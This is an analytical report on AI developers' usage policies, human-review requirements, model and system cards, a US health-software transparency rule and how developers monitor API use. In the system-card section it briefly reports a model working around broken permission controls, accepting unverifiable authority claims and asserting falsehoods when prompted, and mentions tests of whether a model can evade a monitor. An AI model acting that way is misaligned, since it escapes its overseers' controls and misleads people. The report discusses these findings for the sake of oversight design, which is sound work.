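Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies were already unusually detailed in 2024. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as of April that year and found 127 distinct prohibited uses in them. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of these, OpenAI's 46, Meta's 44, and the French company Mistral's 38, while those of a few small developers contained fewer than ten.

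All 30 developers prohibited illegal content, but only eight restricted medical advice. Five, including Google and Meta, restricted legal and financial advice as well. Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek were not among the five. The most distinctive terms Klyman found at DeepSeek barred users from generating content that endangered national security or undermined national unity. Those terms draw on Chinese government guidance, whereas developers elsewhere had more freedom to choose their priorities.

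The 127 categories record what developers prohibited, so they do not show how many developers required human review. Klyman describes one review rule with a numerical threshold. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did not allow customers to post generated content without human intervention anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. Four other developers banned automated posting altogether. AI21 could set a threshold because audience size matters in much the same way for every kind of post, but how long a review should take varies far more from one use to another.

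Klyman also measured the similarity between policies as the share of the 127 categories on which two developers agreed. This measure counts two developers as agreeing on a category when neither prohibits it, so it can make short policies look more alike than they are. The American company Together had seven prohibitions and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. Even if they had shared none, they would still have agreed on 114 of the 127 categories, or 90%. The low scores for the longer policies are more informative. Anthropic's policy agreed with those of six other developers on Amazon's cloud service in less than 60% of categories.

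How a developer released its model could matter more than the length of its policy. Mistral's 38 prohibitions applied to customers of its API, but it also released Mixtral-8x7B, a model from its main series, under a standard open-source licence with no restrictions on use. A company could therefore avoid all of Mistral's conditions by downloading that model. Among developers that had policies, those with open-weight models listed slightly more prohibitions on average than those with closed models (24.5 against 20). One explanation Klyman offers is that a prohibition is less of a burden to a developer that has no means of enforcing it.

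These figures describe policies that are now more than two years old. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten theirs at least twice since then.

### Passing the duty to customers and resellers

A usage policy gets its legal force from a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, makes the policy part of the agreement with anyone who uses Claude through a personal account. Business customers and API users have separate commercial terms. Klyman notes that a model card, by contrast, is not an enforceable contract and seldom appears in a developer's licence or terms of service.

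A developer can use its contract to give customers duties that the developer cannot carry out itself. Anthropic makes the reviewer responsible for what the customer delivers or decides. It also makes customers responsible for whatever their agents do through browsers and connected systems, so a company cannot excuse a breach by saying that nobody told the agent to do it.

Meta went further in the licences for its Llama models. Klyman quotes a clause requiring users to "indemnify and hold harmless" Meta against claims arising from their use of the model. If a rejected tenant sued Meta over a rental tool built on Llama, the tool's maker would have to cover Meta's costs. The clause does not stop the tenant from suing either company. It gives the tool's maker a financial reason to take review seriously, although a small company may not be able to pay. Klyman objects that such policies often burden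 users with duties they are poorly placed to fulfil.

Developers can also decline to promise that a model is fit for a particular job. In American sales law, a seller who knows what a buyer needs a product for, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement, may implicitly guarantee that the product is suitable. Commercial contracts often disclaim this guarantee. Anthropic's usage policy has only a milder warning that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases". A developer can easily write such a general warning without foreseeing specific uses, but it doesn't help a grower or a letting agent work out whether their own use is unsuitable.

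Resellers add another party between the developer and the user. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale of access to Claude. OpenAI requires prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for an application that only uses a model to power its features. A marketplace offering 20 companies' models would need OpenAI's approval, but the maker of a rental tool would not. OpenAI could use the approval process to make the marketplace pass the human review requirement on to its customers, though the policy does not commit OpenAI to doing so.

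A cloud service that passes on a developer's requirements may not enforce them. In 2024, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers with substantially different policies. Klyman points out that such a company would have to build separate enforcement for each policy or apply the strictest rule to every model, and found little evidence that any had used the available tools to enforce developers' policies. Enforcement is harder for open-weight models, because lawyers are unsure whether copyright protects a model's files, and licensees may have no duty to enforce the terms against the next user. Klyman still expects most companies to comply, because they are wary of legal risk and have no interest in prohibited content. That is plausible for bans on malware or hate speech, but less convincing for human review, which an ordinary company can save money by skipping.

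### Tenants, a greenhouse and missing hikers

Three uses show how much depends on a policy's wording. A landlord uses a model to rank applicants for a flat. A commercial grower lets a model read sensors in a greenhouse and decide how much acid and fertiliser to add to the irrigation water. A volunteer rescue group has enough people for one search party, but three hikers are missing in separate places, so it asks a model whom to look for first.

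| Use | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking rental applicants | Listed: qualified reviewer and disclosure | Listed: human review |
| Dosing chemicals in a greenhouse | Covered if the chemicals could injure someone: stop control and independent limits | Probably covered if someone's safety is at stake: human review |
| Choosing which hiker to search for first | Probably not covered | Probably covered: human review |

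Both companies list housing among the areas that need human review, so the landlord has to arrange a review under either policy. Anthropic's policy requires the reviewer to have training or experience in evaluating applications. A couple letting their basement for the first time may have neither, in which case they would have to pay an agent or do without the ranking. OpenAI would accept the couple as reviewers. But it also prohibits evaluating people on the basis of their "personal traits", which, read broadly, would ban many tenant rankings outright. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend that, because it would then have little reason to list housing as an area that needs review.

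For the greenhouse, the requirements depend on the chemicals. If dilute fertiliser can harm only the tomatoes, neither company requires anything. But growers also use concentrated acids that can burn a worker, and dispensing these falls under Anthropic's heading for hazardous materials. A pesticide dose that left residues on food could count as a dangerous industrial process. To dispense acid, the grower would need a pump controller that limits the amount released per hour and shuts the valve if the connection fails.

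OpenAI's policy fits the greenhouse less well. A system that adjusts the dose every ten minutes makes 144 adjustments a day, and the policy doesn't specify whether a person must review each one or can just read the log every morning. Reviewing each one would require the grower to employ someone through the night, while a morning review would come after the acid has gone into the water. Anthropic's rule for machines is much better for this use, and Anthropic could write it without any knowledge of growing tomatoes.

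The hikers are the hardest case for a list to cover. Anthropic's closest entry is priority in triage, but it appears under access to healthcare, and the volunteers are choosing whom to find, not whom to treat. The entry for public benefits and services covers "eligibility" for essential services, and all three hikers are clearly eligible for rescue. The coordinator could reasonably conclude that she needs no reviewer, even though someone could die if the ranking is wrong. If the group also let Claude steer a search drone, the policy would require a qualified person who could stop the drone, but not one to oversee the choice of which hillside to search.

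Anthropic's policy also bans tracking people's location without their consent, including through data that someone has already collected, and a lost hiker cannot consent to the analysis of her phone's last signals. The 2023 and 2024 versions expressly allowed police to analyse data to find missing persons, but the current policy omits that passage and does not mention rescue in its list of permitted kinds of tracking. Anthropic almost certainly does not mean to forbid mountain rescue, since the ban is in a section about surveillance, but a cautious volunteer could not be sure of that from the wording. OpenAI's ban on monitoring people's private information without authorisation raises the same doubt.

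OpenAI's standard fits the hikers' case better, because the search order materially affects their safety and the standard's listed areas are only examples. But the practical benefit is small, because a human has arguably reviewed the ranking if the coordinator reads it and then sends out the search party herself. The clause would clearly prohibit only a system that dispatched the volunteers automatically.

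Neither company specifies how long a review should take, how many errors are acceptable or how much work one reviewer can handle, and neither requires customers to work out these figures themselves. Anthropic's word "meaningfully" presumably rules out approving a list unread, but an employee who gets through 300 applications a day could claim to have reviewed each one meaningfully, and Anthropic has set no standard for disproving that claim. An insurer whose reviewers catch only 10% of the model's errors might satisfy both policies.

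For the rescue group, the most serious omission is the time that review takes. Checking the ranking properly means phoning relatives again, confirming the last known positions and asking who was carrying warm clothes. If that takes 20 minutes, all three hikers spend another 20 minutes in the cold, and the coordinator has to judge for herself whether to send the party out first and check on the way.

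## Model cards and the people who read them

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies in its usage policy what information a reviewer needs. Reviewers most need to know how the model tends to fail. Developers publish this kind of information in model cards and longer versions called system cards. A card is rarely part of a contract, so it can improve oversight only if someone reads it and changes how they work.

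### Cards for models with one job

Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a short document on its purpose, test results and limits. One field names the intended uses and users. Another lists out-of-scope uses, which people might try but should not. Mitchell and colleagues compared this field to the warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a warning not to use a text model on passages shorter than 100 tokens, the word fragments such models process.

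They also wrote two sample cards. The first is for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model is suited to tasks such as finding smiling pictures in an album, but not to judging emotions, because the training photographs were labelled by how faces looked, not by what the people pictured felt. The second is for a model that scores how toxic an online comment is. Its intended uses include supporting human moderators, but the card rules out "fully automated moderation".

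That is a brief oversight instruction. The developer could write it because almost every customer would use the model for the same purpose, scoring comments so that someone can decide what to remove. The test results also helped by showing that an early version did worse on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", so a moderator would know to read those comments herself.

Neither field works as well for a general-purpose model. The intended uses cover most office work, and the out-of-scope uses become a list of prohibited uses, which developers now mostly keep in their usage policies. Wang and colleagues pointed out that test results also become a poor guide to how well the model will do any one customer's job.

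More recent guidance still uses model cards but changes what goes into them. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, and to report the risks to downstream developers through model cards, system cards or similar documents. They also propose that each organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has substantially better information or abilities than others in the supply chain.

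*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, separates minimum practices from further recommendations. For specialised models with open weights, the minimum includes publishing intended uses, limitations and "steps to mitigate harms". The further recommendations include advising downstream developers on how to build safely. Human review could count as one of the mitigation steps, but the guidance leaves that to the model's developer.

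### System cards in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Most of the card reports Anthropic's own tests, in areas from biological weapons to the model's welfare. No heading in the table of contents concerns oversight by customers. For that, Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy, which contains "our requirements for uses in high-risk and other specific scenarios".

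The introduction does mention human review in one product, Claude Security, which scans software for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. Anthropic chose the product's purpose and designed it, so it could also decide where in the process to include a person.

A customer could still learn a lot from the card. The left column below lists some of Anthropic's findings, and the right column lists instructions that a downstream developer might reasonably derive from them. Anthropic doesn't derive these instructions for its customers.

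| Finding in the card | A possible instruction |
|---|---|
| On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gives more right and more wrong answers | Check facts against a source, even if the model expresses no doubt |
| It more often goes along with a system prompt that asks it to assert something false, if it judges the harm to be low | Let the reviewer see the prompt as well as the answer |
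| It accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 | Confirm outside the conversation that a person has the authority they claim |
| The quality of its output varies by language | Test each language separately, with a reviewer who reads it |
| In rare cases it worked around broken permission controls | Keep the approval step in software that the model cannot change |

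The second finding matters for the rental tool because the software company writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each request) and the landlord never sees it. A landlord who reviews only the ranking could not tell whether a strange result came from the model or the prompt.

Most of these findings compare one Claude model with another, so they indicate what to look for but not how often to expect it. Even an absolute figure can mislead. Anthropic found the workarounds, along with a few other breaches, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored in its internal use. At a rate of 0.01%, an insurer with one response for each of 2,000 claims a day would see one such response every five days on average. But Anthropic's staff do different work with different permissions, so the insurer's rate could be much lower or higher. Readers also need to check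 which version each test used, because Fable 5.1, the general release, has safeguards that Mythos 5.1 lacks.

OpenAI's and Google's documents have a similar emphasis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has a chapter on how OpenAI deploys the model internally, but no heading in its first nine chapters concerns how customers should supervise the model. Its longest discussion of oversight is a chapter of about 27 pages on "monitorability", which includes tests of whether the model can evade a monitor. Like Anthropic, OpenAI reports results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. A hospital can use these results to compare how well the two companies' models answer, but the test doesn't measure how well a nurse catches bad answers.

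The mitigations chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards that operate while the model runs, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, measures to control the model itself, and special access for trusted users. Google carries out all of these, and none depends on a customer's reviewer.

This emphasis makes sense because governments and safety researchers read system cards to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, and Anthropic links its card to the framework it uses to comply with Californian and European rules. Requirements for customers also belong in a document that binds them. But the policy requires a review without describing how the model fails, and the card doesn't connect its description of those failures to the review. A customer who wants a usable instruction has to combine the two, and a couple letting their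 basement will not read 200 pages to do that.

They would also have to repeat the work often. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had also published a card for its next models by 11 November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses that card chapter by chapter in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What surveys of many cards have found

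The largest study of model cards, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. The cards came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, but the cards varied greatly in how much they contained. Developers were most likely to fill in the section on training and least likely to fill in those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A reviewer would most want to read the last two.

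In a small intervention, the same team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with more weekly downloads. This suggests that documentation affects which model people choose, but it doesn't show that anyone who downloaded a model read the section on its limitations, let alone supervised the model differently.

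*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, provides newer evidence on the largest companies. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving a point for each item of information a company disclosed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall is probably because the test got harder, with new indicators on usage data and monitoring, and because it covered several companies for the first time. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and with what effects.

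According to the index, five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from being very open. This explanation fits the system cards of 2026, which are long and detailed on the subjects governments and journalists ask about.

*Transparency in AI is on the decline*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reports that companies that release open-weight models tend to disclose more than others, but that Meta and DeepSeek, which also release such models, are "quite opaque". Releasing weights does not guarantee transparency about other matters, including downstream use. Developers may disclose little about downstream use partly because they don't know about it. For example, a developer cannot count the landlords who run its model on their own computers.

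A high score on such an index is also a poor guide to oversight. IBM's 95 means that IBM disclosed nearly everything the researchers looked for, but a company could get full marks on usage statistics by publishing them, without telling customers how to check an answer. Partnership on AI has since looked more closely at what happens after release, reviewing more than 150 documents to see how well 13 providers report on matters such as usage, incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Downstream developers could learn from such provider reports about failures that nobody foresaw at launch, which a card written before launch cannot include.

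Products built on models are documented less thoroughly than the models themselves. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) examined 67 agents and found that their developers shared plenty of information about what the agents could do but much less about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. Most developers still disclosed little about safety, testing or effects on society, and only four agents had a system card of their own.

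This gap is more serious for oversight than the missing chapter in Anthropic's card. The agent's developer decides which actions need approval and what the approver sees, so it could write instructions that the model's developer cannot include in a card for the underlying model.

### What downstream developers want to know

The research on readers consists mostly of small interview studies, all older than today's models. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from the Hugging Face community for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (2023). The practitioners valued information about where a model came from, whether others could reproduce its results, and how easily it would run in different software. They often found these details missing, and models did not always perform as well as their developers claimed.

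Engineers ask these questions when choosing a component. They want to know whether it works before they consider who will check it. An engineer who has found published results unreliable also has good reason to skip the card and run her own tests. This may not weaken oversight, provided she tests the finished product on realistic cases and passes the results on to the people who review its outputs.

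For *Designerly Understanding* (2023), Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design how users interact with software, and gave them a design task involving a language model. The designers often worked with models that others had trained, but had little support for deciding where and how to use them. The paper recommends helping designers understand a model's limitations through documentation and by letting them probe the model directly. In the rental example, a designer decides whether the landlord sees the applications next to the ranking, so a page written for designers might improve oversight more than one written for engineers.

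*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) tested that kind of direct probing. Its starting point was that analysts without training in machine learning increasingly use language models, while the documentation is written mainly for experts. Thirty people, some experts and some analysts without that training, tried ordinary cards and interactive ones that let them experiment with the model. The results supported using interactive features to help non-experts, though participants' needs also depended on the organisations they worked in. A letting agent could use such a card to enter the same six applications in two different orders, and if the ranking changed, she would remember that better than a paragraph about order effects.

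Together the three studies covered 65 people. Interviews on this scale can reveal needs that developers overlooked, but not how common those needs are or what share of customers open a card. The participants also worked mainly with models much simpler than Claude or GPT-6. A company that buys access to either model today may choose it for its price or because its cloud provider already offers it. To find out whether documentation improves oversight, researchers would have to give comparable teams different cards and count the errors each team's reviewers caught.

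Outside analysts certainly read system cards. Mowshowitz has covered so many that he now concentrates on what is new in each. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes how the institute's security centre compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. Such readers can press a developer to test more and report honestly, but a landlord benefits from that only indirectly.

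### The American rule for health-records software

For nearly two years, an American rule has required something close to a model card for software that many doctors use every day. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies electronic health-records software, published the rule in January 2024. It revised the certification criteria for tools that support clinical decisions (ONC, 2024). According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the aim was to give clinicians a consistent set of basic information for judging whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. More than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software in providing care.

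From January 2025, software with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to give its users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary, lists their main subjects: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers also had to manage the risks of predictive tools they supplied as part of their certified software.

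Two of the attributes came close to an oversight instruction. Developers had to describe cautioned uses, meaning tasks, situations or patients for which they advised against the tool. They also had to state its intended role in the decision, such as informing, augmenting or replacing a clinician's management of the patient. The maker of a sepsis alert might caution against using it for newborns and state that it only informs the doctor. The maker of a general writing assistant inside the same records software would find both attributes harder to specify, because a doctor can use it for referral letters as well as treatment plans.

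The agency proposed to abolish the requirement less than a year after it took effect. The proposal appeared on 29 December 2025 and was open for comment until 27 February 2026. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet from the agency, then named ASTP/ONC, describes a plan to "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card requirements. It gives general reasons for cutting certification criteria, such as reducing costs and removing criteria that duplicate other rules, impede innovation, or cover features already well established in the market. The law firm Reed Smith reports more specific reasons in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, saying that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

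The point about clinical utility is a serious one, because requiring a developer to make 31 facts available does not make a doctor open the page. A doctor treating a patient with suspected sepsis has no time to read about the alert's validation. But a hospital committee could have used the same page months earlier to decide whether to buy the alert and which patients to exclude. Less than a year is also a short time to show any effect on patients, so the lack of evidence is a reason to study the cards but only a weak reason to conclude that they are useless.

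ONC finalised the change on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as significantly scaled back. The agency removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 it had planned to remove. It still abolished the model cards, as *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports. It also removed the risk-management duty. The $1.55 billion saving in that title is projected for the whole rule, so it does not show what the cards cost.

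According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, which was scheduled for 28 October. The old requirement therefore formally stands until 27 December 2026. A few amendments take effect later, on 1 January.

Developers may keep publishing the information voluntarily, and FDA's non-binding guidance on decision-support software still recommends that clinicians receive much of it. A large hospital group can write the old list of attributes into its next contract, but a small practice that buys standard records software has less power to negotiate and probably has nobody whose job is to read the information.

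## What developers learn by reviewing and monitoring applications

Developers write model cards before they know how customers will use a model. They can learn more by asking customers about each product before it launches, or by examining the requests that customers send afterwards. OpenAI tried reviewing products before launch in 2020, when it began selling access to its GPT-3 model, but had switched to examining requests by the end of 2022.

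### OpenAI's review of every application

OpenAI (2020) launched its API in June 2020 as a tool for almost any task involving English text. The company acknowledged that it could not anticipate all the consequences. This was one of its reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model's files, because it could restrict access later if a use proved harmful. Every application needed OpenAI's approval before it went live, and reviewers asked questions such as:

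- Does OpenAI currently support this use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the applicant plan to deal with misuse?
- Who will use it?

OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Applicants could reduce the risk by keeping a human in the loop, restricting who could use the product, filtering or shortening its outputs, confining it to one topic, or monitoring it.

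OpenAI's review form asked for a short description and a video of each feature. The video could last up to two minutes and had to show at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Applicants also stated the maximum length of inputs and outputs, who the users were, and how they would reduce the risks. The form mentioned "humans-in-the-loop" only as one example of a safeguard, alongside content filters and limits on use. OpenAI usually replied within two business days. From the form and video, OpenAI could learn what a product did and whether the applicant promised human review, but little about whether the reviewers would have enough time or knowledge.

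According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using the model after nine months, or about one new application a day. The company required safeguards, and human involvement was one option among several, including rate limits (caps on how many requests someone can send in a given period) and user verification and testing.

Some of the most precise conditions concerned length. In the forum thread *Content Completer requirements library*, developers quoted OpenAI's 2021 guidelines, which limited tools that continued a user's text to 30 tokens, or about two sentences. Summarising tools could sometimes accept 150 tokens of input if they also used OpenAI's content filter. In another thread, *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer concluded from a reply that OpenAI might approve an app that split a 600-token passage into four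 requests. The guidelines also barred apps from posting generated text to social media without human intervention, according to *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, a developer's guide.

Some developers complained that established competitors could exceed the length limits. One developer had generated 147 tokens with a rival's writing tool. OpenAI's staff replied that some products had older approvals, that the company was working with selected partners to develop its guidelines, and that many products used other software for some features. Case-by-case review let OpenAI tailor the conditions to each product, but outsiders could not tell why two similar products had different conditions.

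### From approval to monitoring

The changelog in OpenAI's usage policy records how the company's rules changed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Clarified the ban on tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts |
| March 2021 | Added detailed case-by-case requirements |
| November 2021 | Added guidelines on content |
| March 2022 | Reorganised the rules as "App Review" |
| June 2022 | Grouped applications into categories, each with its own requirements |
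| 25 October 2022 | Let developers launch without waiting for approval if they complied with the policies |
| 9 November 2022 | Stopped requiring developers to register applications |

When OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for its API, it kept reviewing applications before they went live. *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022), a joint statement issued in June 2022 with Cohere and AI21 Labs, still listed approval before launch as a possible way to enforce usage rules.

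In October 2022, OpenAI reduced the review to a registration. Developers filled in a new form with a description of about two sentences, a short video and their own confirmation that the product complied. They also had to send an identifier for each end user with their requests. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer called the change "a sort of self-assessment". Two weeks later OpenAI dropped registration as well.

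OpenAI said it stopped requiring developers to register their applications because monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less "up-front friction", according to a developer who quoted the explanation in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributed the end of pre-launch review to better automated monitoring. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority" of apps. None of these statements included figures on misuse before and after the change.

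TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* suggests a commercial motive too. An automated system could handle more applications, and OpenAI was under pressure to make a profit after a large investment from Microsoft. Prices support this inference. When OpenAI wrote its original review form, a million tokens from its davinci model cost about $60, but the model it released in March 2023 cost $2 per million. A small app that used a million tokens a month would then have brought OpenAI $2 a month, hardly enough to pay someone to watch the video. Registration had already ended by then, so the lower price cannot explain why OpenAI ended it, but it would have made individual review harder to bring back.

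The review may have been necessary despite the high approval rate. The developer's guide advised readers to compare their ideas with OpenAI's rules first, so that they would not waste time on something the company would never approve. This advice may have kept some unsuitable products from reaching a reviewer.

### Misuse that OpenAI did not expect

By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malicious software, but it also found misuse that it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It admitted it had sometimes acted more slowly where it had no clear policy.

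OpenAI first limited the length of outputs because it expected misuse to resemble earlier political influence campaigns, in which people wrote long misleading texts. It then tried longer outputs in a pilot study and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

OpenAI gave no figures for the pilot and said it had worked on longer outputs with only a small number of customers. Those customers may have been more careful than average. If the finding is right, the 30-token rule was clear and easy to follow and check, but it mostly addressed the wrong danger. An oversight instruction that tells reviewers to look for the wrong kind of error would have the same flaw.

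OpenAI could correct its rule because it could compare the rule with real traffic, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot see. OpenAI also found that existing test datasets often did not reflect the risks it saw in practice, so more testing before launch might not have revealed the problem.

These lessons mostly concern people who set out to do something OpenAI prohibited. Automated classifiers can often recognise spam or racist text from the words alone, but they are much less useful for detecting that someone skipped a review.

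### What developers can see

What a developer can monitor depends on how people reach the model.

| Access | What the developer can examine | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own product | Whole sessions, including approvals and interruptions | What people do with the results afterwards |
| The developer's API | Requests, answers and the model's use of tools | The rest of the customer's system |
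| An API without data retention | Requests while the system processes them | Past requests |
| A cloud company's service | Whatever the arrangement with the cloud company allows | Often the end users |
| Downloaded model files | Nothing | All use of the model |

A developer has incomplete information about how an application uses its model, even through the developer's own API. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a single session. If an agent makes 40 requests to settle one insurance claim, Anthropic may see 40 unconnected actions.

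When developers sell their models through cloud platforms, other companies may hold some of the records. Databricks requires customers who offer OpenAI's models to outside users to authenticate those users or log their identities or IP addresses. OpenAI would probably need the customer's help to identify a particular user.

Short data retention also limits monitoring. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced a default retention period of 30 days for API data, with stricter options for some customers. If a traveller disputes a refused claim after two months, a developer that keeps logs for 30 days has already deleted the request. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want even shorter retention, because the developer's logs contain copies of confidential files.

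### Why a log does not reveal human review

Suppose two travel insurers send the same claim to a model, and both receive a recommendation to refuse it because the policy excludes skiing. At the first insurer, a clerk reads the file, notices that the customer bought winter sports cover, and pays the claim. At the second, software emails the refusal to the customer immediately. The developer's log is the same for both insurers because the difference arises after the model has answered.

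Logs sometimes contain indirect evidence of human oversight. A clerk might correct the model's output in the same conversation, or an agent might ask for approval before sending an email. But an approval shows only that somebody clicked a button. Even if five minutes passed before the click, the clerk could have spent them reading the relevant file or doing something else.

Anthropic tried to estimate human involvement in its API traffic by having Claude analyse each action together with the instructions and conversation that preceded it. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation may contain a person's message only because the model is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. But it acknowledges that customers may review outputs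 later, where it cannot observe them, so the true rate of human review could be higher or lower than estimated.

A developer could learn more by comparing its log with the customer's records. It could select 50 requests at random and ask the insurer for the final decision on each claim, the reviewer's name and the time the review took. The insurer could invent these records, but that would take more effort than ticking a box to confirm compliance. The developer would need a contractual right to request the records, and the insurer would have to protect its policyholders' data.

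### How people use ChatGPT and Claude

Large usage studies can correct a developer's assumptions about what people do with its models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts, without any researcher reading the messages. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, while total daily messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion.

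The change came mainly from existing users doing different things, not from new kinds of users. This is a problem for any approval system that examines a product only once, because a company could describe its chatbot accurately before launch and its customers could still use it for something else a year later.

In Harvard Gazette's *ChatGPT usage appears ‘more wholesome and practical’ than researchers expected* (2025), David Deming, one of the economists who studied ChatGPT use, says he had expected the uses to be less practical. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Zao-Sanders had earlier estimated, from online posts and articles, that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. In the ChatGPT sample, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection.

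A small share of use can still involve many people. If the 1.9% share also held in June 2025, it amounted to about 50 million messages a day. A developer that wrote instructions only for the most common uses would overlook these messages.

The study excludes business accounts, people under 18, users who opted out of sharing their data for training, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. It therefore misses many workplace uses and much of the misuse that OpenAI had already caught. Its categories describe the topic of a message and the kind of help requested, but not what the user did with the answer, such as whether a landlord used it to reject someone.

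Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, shows how widely uses vary. In a report on usage in November 2025, Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude.ai, its chat service. Anthropic describes this as highly concentrated, but separate oversight rules for those ten tasks would still leave out 76% of use.

Businesses that used Claude through the API were more likely than Claude.ai users to hand over whole tasks. In the September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business uses as automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. People may still have reviewed some of the automated work, since a company can automate the drafting of a letter and have an employee read it before sending it.

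Anthropic's agent study includes some of the least expected uses. Among its examples of API actions are moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory, responding to fire emergencies and retrieving patients' medical records. Anthropic could not tell whether all such actions were real, and it believes that many of the riskiest were tests.

Usage studies are likely to miss the rarest uses. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out groups of similar actions that involve too few actions or customers. If three mountain rescue groups use Claude to decide whom to search for first, that use may never appear in the results. The Economic Index report that Anthropic (2026) published in March covered only 5 to 12 February, so it probably also underrepresents seasonal tasks such as marking summer exams.

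In its June report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and added a survey about how people think AI is changing their work. A similar survey could ask whether anyone checks the model's output, though people might exaggerate how carefully they check.

### How approval habits change with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 agent study is more informative about oversight because much of it concerns the company's own product, Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic can follow whole sessions and see when users interrupt the agent.

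People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops or someone stops it.

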